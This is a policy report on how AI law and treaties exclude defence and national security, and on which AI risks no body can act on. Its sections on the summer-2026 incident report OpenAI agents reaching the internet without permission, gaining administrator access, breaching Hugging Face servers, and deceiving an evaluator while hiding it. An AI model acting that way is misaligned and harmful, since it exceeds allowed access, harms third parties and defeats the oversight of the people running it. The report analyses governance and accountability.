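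Maggiore and colleagues expect a much broader effect. They warn that the authorities could use AI surveillance on climate demonstrations or political protests if the police had national security concerns, and that the exclusion could cover private companies and possibly foreign governments. An anonymous lawyer for the conservative group in Parliament suggested that France could buy satellite pictures from the Chinese government. The warning about protests goes further than the Commission's interpretation, under which the Act covers ordinary policing of a demonstration. But the exclusion does have a weakness, because the authority that wants to use a system makes the first decision about its purpose, and people outside the authority may not learn of that decision.

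Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer who works on digital rights, expects the exceptions to have little practical effect. He told the same journalists that an exception from the Act does not make a practice legal, because national constitutions and other laws still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches legal and ethical issues of AI in Brussels, replied in effect that such protection usually comes after the harm. She added that AI in the public sector often affects vulnerable people who are poorly placed to complain. Her point is especially strong for intelligence services, since people can hardly challenge a face scan they never knew about. Tech Policy Press also notes that it is hard to identify how governments use AI for national security because the programmes are often classified.

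Early enforcement has not clarified where policing ends and national security begins. The Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and regulators could enforce them from that August. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them and that responsibility for enforcement was spread across many national bodies. Without cases, courts have had little opportunity to rule on the boundary.

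Governments and Parliament reopened the AI Act in 2025 and 2026 to simplify how it works. The Commission's November 2025 proposal left Article 2(3) unchanged, and the amending law reached the EU Council for adoption in June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

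## Why do other AI treaties and laws stop at defence and security?

When EU governments kept national security out of the AI Act, they could cite a treaty article that reserves the subject to them. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has 46 member states, works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and includes the European Court of Human Rights. On 17 May 2024 its ministers adopted the Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. The convention is a better test of how much a mandate decides, because it leaves out both national defence and national security while the Council's mandate explains only the defence exclusion.

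### What the 1949 Statute explains

Article 3 of the Council of Europe (2024) treaty, which opened for signature that September, covers the AI activities of public authorities and of companies acting for them. Matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention". The exemption for national security is optional, as a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, with the understanding that it conducts them consistently with international law and with respect for its democratic institutions.

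A government may therefore apply the treaty to its intelligence services, but not to its army. This also affects what other parties may raise at the treaty's Conference of the Parties, which can recommend how to interpret the text. Delegates could reasonably ask how a government decides what counts as national security, but a question about targeting software would be out of order.

The Council of Europe has kept national defence out of its scope since ten states founded it in May 1949, a month after the creation of NATO. The exclusion is in Article 1(d) of its Statute. According to the explanatory report on its AI treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters "decided to use language taken from" that article. They added that international law still covers military AI.

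The report cites no such source for the national security option, but it does limit it. The option applies only to the extent that an activity relates to national security, whoever carries it out. A dual-use system stays within the convention when it is intended for another use, and so does ordinary police work, provided national security interests "are not at stake". If the police use AI to investigate a group planning to attack a power station, the case is both a criminal investigation and a matter of national security. The EU's exclusion covers only AI used exclusively for purposes such as national security, so the AI Act would probably apply, but a government could treat the same investigation as outside the convention.

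### How national security moved out of the treaty

A committee of Council of Europe member states, the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Israel and Japan, negotiated the convention between 2022 and 2024. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the committee's chair proposed, excluded only defence. It let laws restrict certain rights, such as the right to have a person review an AI decision, for national security and several other reasons, but only where necessary in a democratic society. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) kept the defence exclusion and again had none for national security.

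The next version, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023), complicates the explanation from the Statute because the draft's scope article excluded neither defence nor national security. Governments could make exceptions to the treaty's principles for either field, but only exceptions that their own law and international obligations already permitted. The chair and the secretariat drafted that article under the same Statute, so they evidently did not think the Statute required a blanket exclusion. Even without one, the Statute would have limited what the organisation itself could do about military AI.

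By December the defence exclusion had returned, and the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offered four versions of a national security clause. The narrowest let a party restrict particular provisions when necessary to protect "essential" national security interests. The version closest to the final text did not require a party to apply the treaty to activities protecting essential interests, "if such activities are conducted" consistently with international law.

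The negotiators then widened that version with two small changes, deleting "essential" and replacing "if" with "with the understanding that". Under the December wording, a critic could have argued that an unlawful surveillance programme failed the condition and was therefore covered by the treaty. The final wording makes that argument harder, because an understanding about how governments will behave is not clearly a condition. The published drafts do not show which governments asked for either change.

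Only potential parties to the convention could join the drafting group, so observers could not follow the last stage of the negotiations. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, attended the plenary meetings. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), she told the Assembly that the drafting group settled the scope at the very end and left no time for meaningful debate.

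She also rejected the idea that the organisation lacked authority, writing that the Council of Europe "does not have limited competences in the area of national ...". The European Convention on Human Rights already applies to intelligence agencies, which must show that any interference with rights has a legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. The organisation's updated data protection convention also covers national security, with exceptions. She conceded that the Statute excludes national defence, but pointed out that human rights treaties still apply when military activities interfere with people's rights.

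The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, Amnesty International and others also objected to the national security clause. A conference of non-governmental organisations argued that governments had no reason to exempt their security services, since the treaty creates no new human rights and only adapts existing ones to AI. A government could use the same premise to claim that the exemption does people little harm because they keep their existing rights, but they would lose the protection of the treaty's specific duties, which include documenting systems, assessing their risks and giving people enough information to contest a decision. Ævarsdóttir noted that a party relying on the national security clause does not even have to report on it.

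Her committee proposed deleting the defence exclusion and allowing restrictions for defence or security only where necessary. The Assembly adopted its opinion by 66 votes to none on 18 April 2024, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. But the Assembly can only advise, and a month later the ministers adopted the treaty with both exclusions intact.

### Companies, signatures and one ratification

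The same negotiators disagreed about private companies. The first drafts treated companies like public authorities, and the ministers' instructions had called for a treaty "of a transversal character", one that cuts across sectors. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, warned that a treaty limited to public bodies would contradict that aim. Some governments would not accept equal treatment of companies and public authorities. Campaigners wrote to Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, that if the treaty clashed with American law, the United States should take an exception rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards.

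Governments wrote a narrower treaty than the mandate called for. In the final compromise, each party must address the risks from private companies, but it can choose how and must declare its choice. It can apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", which the explanatory report says may be voluntary. Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticised the clause for making the law less certain and predictable when private companies develop and deploy so much AI.

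The concessions attracted signatures but hardly any ratifications. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member state. It is therefore not yet binding on anyone, more than two years after it opened for signature.

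The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies mainly through the AI Act. Its proposal to join, reproduced by EU Monitor, states that both instruments exclude national security and cites the EU treaty article on national security. The convention will therefore not close the AI Act's national security gap for EU countries.

### Purpose, employer or computer system

Some national laws contain similar exclusions but define them differently. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, does not apply to AI used solely for national defence or national security, and leaves the details to a presidential decree. It treats the analysis of biometric data in criminal investigations as high-impact AI, so the Act can cover a face recognition program used by detectives but not a version used only by the security services. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, excludes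 activities that serve only defence, security or cryptography.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025, would have excluded any product, service or activity "under the direction or control of" the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies, whatever its purpose. For example, the law would not have covered a system that scheduled soldiers' dental appointments if the defence minister controlled it.

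In the United States, whether AI is exempt depends on the type of computer system it belongs to. Rules that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 require federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, maintain human oversight and let affected people appeal. The rules exempt AI that is "a component of a National Security System". Federal law defines such systems as those used for intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons, or otherwise critical to military and intelligence missions. The definition leaves out routine administration such as payroll, so the rules would still cover AI that the Pentagon used for that work.

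The US exemption for defence and national security AI has survived two changes of administration. President Trump's 2020 order on government use of AI excluded "AI used in defense or national security systems". The Biden administration kept the exemption in its 2024 rules, and Trump's officials kept it in 2025 while rewriting much of the rest. As with the UN's limit to civilian AI, either path dependence or an interest in sparing the armed forces from regulation would explain this.

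### Have governments written the separate rules?

Governments have good reasons to regulate military and intelligence AI separately. A public register of face recognition systems helps people challenge the police, but listing intelligence tools would help adversaries evade them. Commanders answer for attacks and can be criminally liable for war crimes they should have known about and failed to prevent. Giving a civilian regulator a veto over their equipment could make it less clear who is responsible. Armed forces also have their own body of law. For example, Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful.

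Each of these is an argument for different rules, and whether governments have written them depends on the field. Some have done so for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. Britain's defence ministry issued a policy on dependable AI in November 2024. There is less evidence of such rules elsewhere. Only a minority of the protocol's parties are known to review weapons regularly, and some governments may not consider software that only suggests targets a weapon at all.

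In Europe, judges have supplied most of the control over intelligence work. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications lacked adequate safeguards, including independent authorisation at the outset. Judges and inspectors with security clearance can provide such safeguards, so secrecy justifies using different inspectors but not going without inspection. However, the judgment covers the collection and searching of messages, not how an agency should test a model that ranks the people who sent them.

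The United States came closest to a separate regime for AI in national security. In October 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum with a framework that banned some uses, such as removing people from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The framework also required risk assessments for other high-impact uses, but officials could waive the requirements. Because the memorandum was a president's instruction to his own agencies, a successor could change it without Congress, and nobody harmed by a breach could sue under it. The American and British rules on military AI have a similar weakness, since the institution that must follow them can also change them.

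### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier then tried to set limits by contract. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on classified networks, wanted to exclude two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The talks failed in late February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage.

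Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Anthropic otherwise supported military and foreign intelligence work.

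Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. They mainly objected to a company deciding how the armed forces operate. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a commander cannot pause an operation to ask a supplier for permission. Anthropic's defenders could answer that any company may decline to sell a service for some uses, and that the government was free to buy from someone else. The designation went further than changing suppliers, because it penalised the company for its terms.

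Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The company had denied that it could alter or switch off a model already running on military systems. On 13 October it asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

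Both cases concerned the government's power to blacklist a supplier, so neither settled how the military may use AI. Contracts are a weak substitute for rules. A limit in one company's contract does not bind its competitors, and the public may never see the terms. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement allowed all lawful uses and ruled out using the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could therefore loosen that limit by revising its own policy.

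The Pentagon's standard contract clause allows "any lawful use", so its limits depend on the law, and the main AI laws and treaties leave out defence and security. If Congress banned fully autonomous weapons, the clause would exclude them from every contract, and Anthropic would not need to ask for an exception.

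## Which AI risks have no body that can act on them?

Contract limits like Anthropic's matter most where no public body can set limits. Formally, every serious AI risk has such a body, because the Security Council may take up anything that threatens international peace. But its permanent members disagree about AI, so in practice the governance of each risk depends on whichever treaty, agency or national law happens to cover it.

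For each of eight risks, the table below shows the highest of the four steps of governance that states have reached worldwide and the highest that any one country or group has reached. A general treaty counts if it prohibits or limits the harm itself, whatever tool is used. The law of armed conflict does not count, because governments still disagree about what it requires of AI.

| Risk | Highest step worldwide | Highest step in one country or group | What blocks the next step worldwide |
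|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Recommended on (General Assembly) | Bound by rules (Pentagon directive, for US forces) | Consensus rule in the CCW |
| AI-assisted targeting | Discussed (informal exchanges in Geneva) | Recommended on (REAIM summits) | The Assembly has given no body a mandate beyond discussion |
| AI in nuclear command | Recommended on (General Assembly) | Voluntary promises by some nuclear-armed states | Six nuclear-armed states voted against the Assembly's text |
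| AI-enabled cyberattack | Recommended on (General Assembly, through voluntary norms for states) | Bound by rules (Budapest Convention of 2001, for crimes) | Consensus rule in the Global Mechanism |
| AI-assisted biological weapons | Bound by rules (Biological Weapons Convention) | Checked for compliance (EU AI Office, for models on the EU market) | No agreement on verification |
| State surveillance | Bound by rules (International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights) | Checked for compliance (European Court of Human Rights) | The covenant's committee reviews states but cannot order changes |
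| Loss of control | Discussed (Scientific Panel, Security Council) | Checked for compliance (EU AI Office, for models on the EU market) | Only the Security Council could bind states, and its permanent members can veto |
| Harm from models used only inside a company | Discussed (Security Council) | Bound by rules (California) | The same veto; most national rules also begin at release |

Only two of the eight risks, biological weapons and surveillance, fall under binding worldwide treaties, and both treaties predate modern AI by decades. The worldwide texts that states have drafted with AI in mind only make recommendations. The EU and California have gone further on civilian risks, but the EU's law does not cover armies or intelligence services, and California's does not count lawful activity of the federal government as a catastrophic risk.

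Loss of control is the clearest case of a forum gap, meaning that no existing body can take the next step on the risk. For this risk, the UN has a panel that may only assess evidence and a dialogue limited to discussion. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, have a body that could write binding rules if its members agreed.

### Nine weeks in the summer of 2026

The best evidence on how this works in practice comes from a case involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person approving each action. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the case, mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures. On 26 May an OpenAI team noticed that agents in a cyber security evaluation were reaching the internet without permission, but did not shut them down. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June,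 and staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July another alert revealed that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system. OpenAI took partial measures and resumed the work on 7 July.

For those six weeks only OpenAI could act, because no one else knew about the escape. The EU's duties for powerful models had applied since August 2025 and California's frontier AI law since January 2026, but neither clearly required a company to report an escape that had not yet hurt anyone outside the company.

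Between 10 and 13 July, about 700 of the agents helped break into Hugging Face. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. The police now had authority to act, since unauthorised access to computers is a crime, but they had no suspect. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that the agents were its own and announced it the next day. It shut down the research models on 23 July and found a last copy still running on 29 July.

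Four days later, on 2 August, the EU's AI Office gained the power to demand documents from AI companies, test their models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The office is part of the European Commission, and the unit using these powers had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. In the United States, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and several attorneys general acting individually opened inquiries. All of these bodies have authority over companies, but none could have intervened before the harm without information that only OpenAI held.

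The incident was one of several. Stanciuc mentions an earlier case in May involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached outsiders' systems during similar tests. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister announced in September that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics. Agents also took over a German wiki. Outside researchers discovered the takeover after all existing monitoring had missed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

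### What the UN's scientists could add

On 21 September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel treats control as lost once people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. The summer's events came close to this definition but did not fully meet it, because OpenAI stopped the agents once it decided to.

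The Panel drew an obvious lesson, that OpenAI had neglected basic cyber security, and a more serious one, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Stronger security might not be enough to stop such agents, since a more capable one could understand the safeguards and plan around them. The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It argued that stopping this incident does not prove people will keep control of more capable agents, and that uncertainty about the risk is not evidence of safety.

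The Panel suggested that keeping AI safe may no longer be a task for companies alone but also one of "collective security", because a failure in one company can spread across borders. "Collective security" is a Security Council term, and the Council met on frontier AI two days later. On its web page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Panel adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is a strong argument for an international body that collects reports, but the Panel did not recommend creating one. It reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cyber security as options for governments to consider.

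The restraint follows from the Panel's mandate, which calls for reports that are relevant to policy but not prescriptive. Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, could go further when he briefed the Council as an expert. Xinhua reported that he asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. The Panel could write its brief because the agents escaped from a civilian company. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it could not have written the brief if the same agents had escaped from a military laboratory.

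### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The only new international arrangement that month was made outside the UN. Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May to start a government dialogue on AI. The last official one had taken place two years earlier (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, they added a communication channel for AI incidents. Before the visit, economic officials had discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

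*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two governments' announcements side by side. They match closely, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI. Both governments promise a channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with an exchange by or in November 2026. Neither government's sentence on the channel defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

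A channel is still worth having. Logogram's earlier proposal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, warned that without one, either side could misread a malfunctioning AI system and escalate. If AI agents that an American company had lost control of broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for a state attack, and a call from Washington within the hour could prevent retaliation. China's government also has domestic reasons to take part. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Logogram.

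The two governments needed no mandate to set up the channel, since states may agree on anything lawful between themselves. That probably explains why they managed it within months while the Council produced no text. But the channel leaves out other countries, including Australia and Germany, where agents had intruded. It also doesn't require AI companies to tell their own governments anything. If OpenAI had taken eight weeks to tell officials in Washington, those officials would have had nothing to pass on in the meantime.

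### When does EU law reach a model that nobody can buy?

The models that caused the trouble were still in testing, and most AI law applies only at later stages. Under the EU AI Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU in the course of business, whether or not it charges. It puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for first use in the EU or begins to use it there itself.

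The second trigger covers a company's own use of complete systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, but does not apply to the general-purpose models underneath them. A bank in Frankfurt that builds such a program for its own recruiters must therefore comply, even if it never sells a copy. A laboratory in San Francisco whose researchers run an unreleased model on their own computers appears to meet neither trigger in the EU.

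The Act also excludes research, testing and development before release, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that companies use only for research or prototyping before placing them on the market. Zhang Ying (2026), in a commentary for the Chinese outlet Internet Law Review, calls the combined effect a structural gap, because lawmakers had a finished product in mind. The research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose. Agents that leave a laboratory without permission would hardly fit that definition.

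This matters because the Act's strongest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it falls in this category, and that developers must consider its use in agents. But these duties begin when a company places the model on the market, and OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal research model it never released.

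Lawyers disagree about whether that settles the matter. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope. There are at least two arguments for this view. The first is that the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and count later development by the same company as part of the same model. The second is that a recital says the duties do not apply to a company's own model in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights, so other internal uses might count.

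A company might train a model and never sell it. If its researchers only test the model's hacking skills, the research exclusion probably applies. If the company built the model by further training one already on sale in Europe, the Commission's reading would extend the duties that apply to the older model to the new one. If the company uses the model to run part of a service for European customers, the recital suggests that the duties apply too, although recitals only help interpret a law and are not binding on their own. The same model could move between these situations within a month, and people outside the company would not know.

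*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. The word "chiefly" in OpenAI's account may matter because it implies that other models took part, and Article 55 would apply if one of them was already on the market. It would be less clear whether the duty covers an intrusion by unreleased models alone.

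The AI Office has acted before the legal question is settled. By the end of August it had sent requests for information on systemic risks to more than 30 developers, according to Zhang Ying. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's intrusions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. OpenAI has also filed an incident report on the German wiki. Neither the requests nor the report proves that the Act applies to unreleased models, since a company may answer a regulator to stay on good terms and still dispute its authority if it faces a fine.

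### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act is worded generally, and much of the detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers may sign the code or show that they comply with the Act in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Its rules on loss of control are some of the most detailed that any public body has endorsed.

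The code also fills a gap in what counts as an incident. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). A break-in that copies code and passwords does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The code separately lists serious cyber security breaches, including cyberattacks that involve the model, and gives signatories five days to send a first report. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the report must cover the chain of events, the model involved, the harm and the company's response. It also states that the obligations apply throughout the model's life cycle, not only during deployment.

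The Act's duties still depend on a model being placed on the market. A voluntary code can explain those duties, but it cannot extend them to models outside the Act's scope. A signatory that reported an incident with a purely internal model would be fulfilling a voluntary commitment, and the AI Office would have uncertain grounds for fining one that failed to report.

### California starts from the company

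California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models that developers use internally, even if they never sell or release them. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally evades their oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. Zhang Ying adds that the law counts the computing power used in later retraining towards its threshold, and that an Illinois statute lists development among its triggers.

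The thresholds for harm are high, however. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and the UN Panel found that OpenAI's agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a company could still be disputing that after the 15-day deadline.

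SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to follow its own published framework, but officials cannot order it to stop an experiment. The summaries on internal use are also confidential. Still, the law gives a public office a regular reason to ask what a company is doing with models it has not released. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must address risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. The July incident supports this view, since the risk to Hugging Face did not come from the model's release.

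### A ban without inspectors

The prohibition on biological weapons is extremely broad and already covers AI, but no body is responsible for checking whether states obey it.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and now has nearly 190 parties. Article I forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Its drafters made the ban depend on purpose because any list of forbidden germs would soon be out of date. A laboratory may keep a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine, but keeping the same virus is illegal if the state means to use it as a weapon. The same rule automatically covers agents designed with the help of AI.

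The Biological Weapons Convention does not prohibit a company from selling an AI model, because a model is neither a biological agent nor a toxin and nearly all its uses are peaceful. Two other articles come closer to covering AI models. Article III forbids parties to help anyone make biological weapons, and Article IV requires each party to prevent their development on its territory. A government could reasonably conclude that Article IV obliges it to make companies test whether their models would help a would-be attacker. But the article does not explicitly require such tests, and no international body can make a government interpret it that way.

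A ban based on purpose is also difficult to verify, because equipment does not show what it is used for. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation that inspects chemical plants, but the Biological Weapons Convention has only a support unit in Geneva with a handful of staff. The Soviet Union, which helped to draft the biological convention, secretly ran a very large weapons programme for years after joining, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it only in 1992. Parties spent more than six years negotiating a protocol on inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of biotechnology companies and defence laboratories. In 2022 the parties set up a working group that took up compliance and verification again and decides by consensus.

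A party to the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of a breach can complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Russia was the first to do so, in 2022, when it accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. Its proposal for an investigation received two votes in favour and three against, with ten abstentions. Most members did not believe the accusation, so the vote is weak evidence of how the Council would treat a well-founded one. But a permanent member could veto any investigation of itself.

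The convention already forbids states to make biological weapons, but it does not provide for testing AI models. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop these weapons would therefore be more useful if it came with the common testing standards he also suggested to the Council. The EU has made a start, because its code requires developers of models that could help terrorists to assess biological risks, and the AI Office can check their work.

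### Does existing law already cover most of this?

Some critics think the search for a body with authority over "loss of control" misdescribes the problem. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the Hugging Face breach was an ordinary failure of safeguards, for which a company can be held responsible under existing law. OpenAI's managers set the goals, loosened some of the rules and chose to resume the tests after a serious alert. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that the agents could not be controlled, and they warn that investigators who start by asking why a model misbehaved risk "building the company's defense for it". In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a similar case against the UN Panel's brief. They think liability for corporate misconduct is already sufficient grounds for action and doesn't rely on a contested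 story about catastrophe.

The dates support Nguyen and colleagues. OpenAI had three warnings before the intrusion and needed no new treaty to act on the first. The Federal Trade Commission and the state attorneys general did not need a mandate on AI either, because they already police companies' conduct towards the public. Part of the dispute is about wording, though. The Panel can be right that training produced agents that concealed their actions even if, as Nguyen and colleagues argue, the company is responsible for that training.

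Existing law is harder to apply to agents than this account suggests. Computer crime laws generally punish people who intend to gain unauthorised access. Zhang Ying observes that a person who had done what the agents did would have committed a series of crimes, but Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Negligence claims do not require intent. The Panel accepted that they can make companies bear some of the costs of unsafe activity, but raised hard questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to pay.

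Liability also depends on victims finding out who harmed them. For five days after its disclosure, Hugging Face did not know who had harmed it, and it might never have found out if OpenAI had kept quiet. Outsiders had to discover the takeover of the German wiki. Liability therefore requires a duty to report incidents early, but it is unclear how far that duty covers internal models.

Britain and the United States set up the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and a year later nine countries and the EU formed an international network. Members test models jointly and compare their methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July and hosted on the website of Singapore's institute, lists loss-of-control risk assessment and secure testing facilities among its priorities. The institutes have engineers, which the Security Council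 lacks, and they can exchange findings without a vote.

Most AI safety institutes see a company's models only when the company agrees, and they cannot order it to stop a test. China is not a member of the institutes' international network. Governments can also change an institute's priorities without consulting anyone. In 2025 Britain replaced "safety" in its institute's name with "security", and the United States replaced it with "standards and innovation". The institutes could have advised OpenAI in May 2026 if it had asked them.

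Existing law is strongest when a known company harms an identifiable victim in the same country, as happened in July. It is much weaker when the victim is abroad. It is weaker still when a state's forces or intelligence services run the system, because foreign governments are largely immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts, and regulators that oversee AI companies rarely have authority over armies.

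## Do mandates decide the outcome, or do states use them as reasons?

Governments wrote the mandates behind all these gaps and could rewrite them, so the gaps could persist for two reasons. One is that mandates determine what a body can do. States limited the UN's scientific panel to civilian AI and required the CCW's expert group, the GGE, to decide by consensus. Those limits now bind even governments that regret them, because changing them takes an agreement that is hard to reach. The other possible reason is that states with an interest in avoiding rules cite whichever mandate is convenient, and would object to the cost, the timing or the list of participants if the mandate were wider.

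The CCW conference of November 2026 fits either account. Diplomats argued into the early hours over whether to "negotiate" or "elaborate" an instrument, which they would hardly have done if they thought the wording of a mandate made no difference. But Russia fought over the word because it already opposed a treaty.

In most cases it is hard to tell whether a mandate or a state's interest decided the outcome, because governments that want no rules tend to be found where the mandate allows none. A few comparisons can distinguish the two. If a government gives each forum a different objection but opposes new rules in all of them, its interest explains its position better than any mandate does. If a country's vote changes when a new government takes office and the mandate stays the same, the mandate cannot have caused the change. The strongest evidence that mandates decide outcomes would be a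 case in which a majority wanted action, no powerful state blocked it, and the wording alone stopped it.

### One committee, two American votes

The First Committee's mandate did not change between 2024 and 2025. In both years, the Netherlands and South Korea introduced a resolution there on AI in the military domain. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution under President Biden and against the 2025 one under President Trump.

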